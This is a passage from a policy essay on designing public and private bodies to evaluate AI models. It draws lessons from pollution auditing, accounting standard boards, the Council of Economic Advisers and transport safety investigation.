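An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, supports this approach. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For two years, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of factories and paid the auditors from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then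 polluted less.

The AI proposal has weaknesses that the Gujarat scheme did not have. Pollution is measured in agreed units, so a second inspector can show that the first one lied, but an AI auditor who missed a dangerous ability can blame the test setup or bad luck. If paying the fees is optional, the companies most in need of an audit may refuse. Congress also considered neutral assignment for credit rating agencies in 2010 but left the decision to the SEC, which studied the idea and never adopted it.

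Auditors also need a standard to check against. Gadinis suggests copying the international accounting board, which began in 1973 as an association of professional accounting bodies. In 2001 it became a separate board whose members work full time, leave their previous employers and are paid by a foundation. Government regulators can veto appointments to the board but can't rewrite its standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions now require.

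Private standard-setters can still give in to pressure. In the early 1990s the equivalent American board planned to make companies count employee stock options as an expense. In 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 against the plan, and the board shelved it for a decade. An AI standards board would probably face similar pressure from companies worth far more.

### What economics had that AI evaluation lacks

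All of these models fit certain features of AI poorly, and so does the economic one. Economists had advantages that made their advisory bodies easier to design.

Economics is a large university discipline. American universities award more than a thousand economics doctorates a year and employ many more economists than the Federal Reserve does. The Council of Economic Advisers can therefore borrow professors who have university jobs to return to, and academics such as Christina and David Romer can check official work without working for the government. AI evaluation has few such people, which makes both staff rotation and outside review harder. Governments could fund university posts and computing power, but training enough people would take years.

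Researchers had decades of public forecasts and outcomes, so they could show that the Federal Reserve's forecasting lead had faded. AI tests stop being useful too quickly to build up such a long record. Once every leading model scores close to 100% on a test, the test can't distinguish between them.

Price statisticians have a milder version of this problem when products disappear from the shops. They price the old and new products in the same month and join the two series. AI evaluators could do something similar by running some models on both an old test and its replacement. A convenient scale for this is the log-odds:

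log-odds = ln(success rate / failure rate)

Suppose model A solves 80% of an old test and model B solves 90%. On a harder test, B solves 30% and a newer model, C, solves 60%. In log-odds, B is 0.81 ahead of A and C is 1.25 ahead of B, so C is 2.06 ahead of A. On this scale, C would solve about 97% of the old test, where its lead over B would be only about 7 percentage points, compared with 30 on the harder test. Linking tests this way works only if they measure the same ability, and the errors grow with every new link. Any public body could start a linked series now with open-weight models, but for closed models it would need a right of access that lasts from one release to the next.

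A survey of thousands of employers doesn't depend on any one of them, and its statistics conceal each employer's answers. If an average covers only two AI companies, each can use its own figure to work out the other's. With five, each can still make a good guess. Having so few companies weakens any system that promises them anonymity and makes testers more dependent on each company's goodwill. The best remedy is a law that requires companies to give access and lets the government publish results by name, as the Federal Reserve does with its bank stress tests. The small number of companies does make bank-style supervision affordable.

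Economics changes more slowly than AI. An economist who learned to forecast inflation ten years ago still knows most of what the job requires. In AI, annual reports and long rulemaking procedures fall behind, and experience becomes outdated sooner. Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying how a company tests and monitors its models, rather than one version at one moment. This helps with frequent updates, but a company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model, so someone has to keep testing the models too.

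Most of what economists find is safe to publish within a few years, while some AI findings would help attackers for much longer. Secrecy weakens publication rights, and it weakens outside review because most professors can't see the evidence. Tiered reports would help, but a small group of reviewers with security clearance can't replace a profession of critics. Secrecy is probably the hardest problem to fix.

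### Economics was immature in 1946

One reply is that economics was not ready either when Congress created the CEA in 1946. In 1945 government economists predicted that eight million Americans would be out of work by the following spring, but the number stayed below three million. The monthly unemployment survey was only six years old in 1946, and the United States published its first official figures for gross national product in 1942. If Congress had waited until economists could forecast reliably, it might never have created the council.

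Official work also improved economics. In 1932 the Senate asked for estimates of national income, and the Commerce Department borrowed Simon Kuznets from a private research institute, the National Bureau of Economic Research, to produce them. His 1934 report showed that national income had fallen by about half since 1929. The department then took over the estimates and published them regularly. Later, the CEA's Arthur Okun and the Federal Reserve's model builders gave other economists tools to use and criticize. AI evaluation bodies have begun to do the same. UK AISI gives away its testing software, and the US center has published methods for others to comment on.

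This is a strong argument for creating an evaluation body without waiting for better tests, but a weaker one for letting early tests stop a release, since the CEA could only advise. Kuznets could also use tax records and censuses that the government already collected by law, whereas AI companies hold most of the records that testers need. Economists had decades to improve their measurements, while AI testers may have to improve theirs between one model and the next.

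### Models that could work together

Kuznets's work needed a private institute to develop a new measure and a government department to keep producing it. In AI, an institute like Wallsten's could develop the measures and a public testing staff could keep producing them, and neither would need to regulate anyone.

A separate regulator could then decide what to do with the results, as in American transport. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and recommends changes but can't order them, and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. Congress took the board out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it would not be investigating the department it belonged to. The department has to respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days. A public AI testing staff could have the same relationship with a regulator, including an industry-funded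 one.

The public staff could also catch a regulator that was too lenient. If an industry-funded body or private auditors passed most models, the staff could retest a random sample of them, as inspectors repeated the measurements in Gujarat. This would supply some outside evidence of the kind that exposed the Nasdaq dealers. The staff would need their own budget and right of access, because otherwise the regulator could avoid embarrassment by withholding models from them.

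Governments would probably have to choose between bank-style supervisors and an industry-funded regulator, because the two would do much of the same work and compete for the same people. But several of the rival plans rely on a competent public testing staff. Thomas would build the supervising agency out of part of the US testing center, Cato would have the center set minimum standards, and a federal clearinghouse would need enough experts to tell good auditors from bad ones. With $10 million a year and no permanent director, the center couldn't do any of these jobs well.
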